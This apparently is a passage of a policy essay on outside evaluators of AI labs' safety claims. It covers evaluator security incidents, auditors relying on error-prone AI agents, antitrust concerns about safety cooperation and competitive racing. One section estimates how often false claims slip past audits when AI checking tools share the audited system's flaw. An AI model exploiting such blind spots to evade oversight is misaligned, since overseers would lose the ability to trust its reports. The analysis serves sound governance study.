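The evidence a rival most wants to see often reveals how the lab builds its models. Evaluators reduce this problem because they can examine the confidential evidence and publish only their conclusions. Transluce will also give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody other than the executives will be able to compare them with the published report.

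An outsider who holds several labs' secrets is a tempting target, however. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Keeping evaluators on company premises and machines, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, limits what a thief could get from an evaluator's own systems.

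### Auditors who depend on the same AI tools

After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigated OpenAI's agents. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), published by Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that they initially had two days on site and eventually six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which their report described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

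If the auditor's tools miss half of the false claims they examine, the chance of a clean result in the 5% audit rises from 36% to about 60%. If the tools share the flaw that produced the false claims, the chance could be close to 100%. Even without a shared flaw, judging research is hard for AI models. Kumari reports a test in which an AI model agreed with experienced human researchers about safety research proposals 60% of the time.

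Switching to another company's model is only a partial remedy, because the two models may share errors. It helps more to treat a reported problem differently from a report of no problems. A problem that an agent reports and a person confirms is real however unreliable the agent is, but an agent's failure to find any is only weak evidence that none exist. Auditors can therefore use AI to search widely while people read the important claims themselves.

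### Antitrust and the charge of a cartel

Competitors who cooperate on safety may break competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* argues that labs cooperate in the same areas where they compete, because a company that helps set a safety threshold affects when a rival's model can pass it. Courts would ask whether the cooperation stays close to its stated purpose and whether its members shaped the standards to suit themselves. A sincere concern for safety wouldn't decide the case. The federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them when AI Central wrote in 2026.

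The antitrust risk depends on the arrangement. A lab that publishes its own data, or lets an evaluator publish a report, hasn't agreed with a competitor to do anything. Joint testing involves more contact, but it can be limited to test results. An agreement on how fast to develop carries the most risk, because it resembles companies agreeing to restrict output. An analysis that AI Central cites proposes that Congress exempt safety work. ICLE, a law and economics centre, suggested protecting research collaborations whose members hold less than 25% of the market, which would probably exclude a collaboration among the leading labs.

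Some critics think the labs would welcome standards that keep others out. In the Tom's Hardware article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute warns against letting companies "form a safety cartel". The AI governance researcher Kristy Loke finds it suspicious that American labs called for pacing just as Chinese open-weight models were undercutting their prices. Both also think many of the safety concerns are genuine.

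A danger can be real even when the labs warning about it have mixed motives, but those motives are a good reason for someone other than the leading labs to write the standards. Von Thun points to the European Union's AI Act, which sets testing and reporting duties for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. OpenAI could easily host six evaluators for months, but doing so could ruin a company with 30 employees, so requirements should grow with a model's capabilities. Developers of open-weight models have an advantage under some of these checks, since anyone can test their models without asking, although their training records can be as private as anyone else's.

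### When the rival believes the claim and races anyway

A competitor that can check whether a safety claim is true may still gain by moving first. In the two-lab example at the start, each lab did better by proceeding, whatever the other did. Lab B would therefore proceed even if evaluators proved to it that lab A was waiting and that A's safety claims were honest.

Proof would help in the example based on Aumann's game, because B lacks only the assurance that A will hold back. An evaluator inside A could provide that assurance. Checking can also raise both labs' estimates of the danger, and high enough estimates would stop the race in the first example too.

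Confirming a rival's safety claim can increase competitive pressure. A lab that learns its rival's next model is safe also learns that no safety problem will delay that model, and may cut its own precautions to keep up.

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all publicly backed Amodei's September essay proposing the evaluators. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*, Anthropic released a new model on 7 October, OpenAI began a worldwide rollout the same day, and Google announced a workplace agent the next day. Those products may well have been safe to release, but support for outside checks evidently didn't slow the launches. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on decisions about development. The terms that OpenAI and Anthropic have announced mostly concern what evaluators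 can see and publish, and let the lab decide what to do about a bad result.
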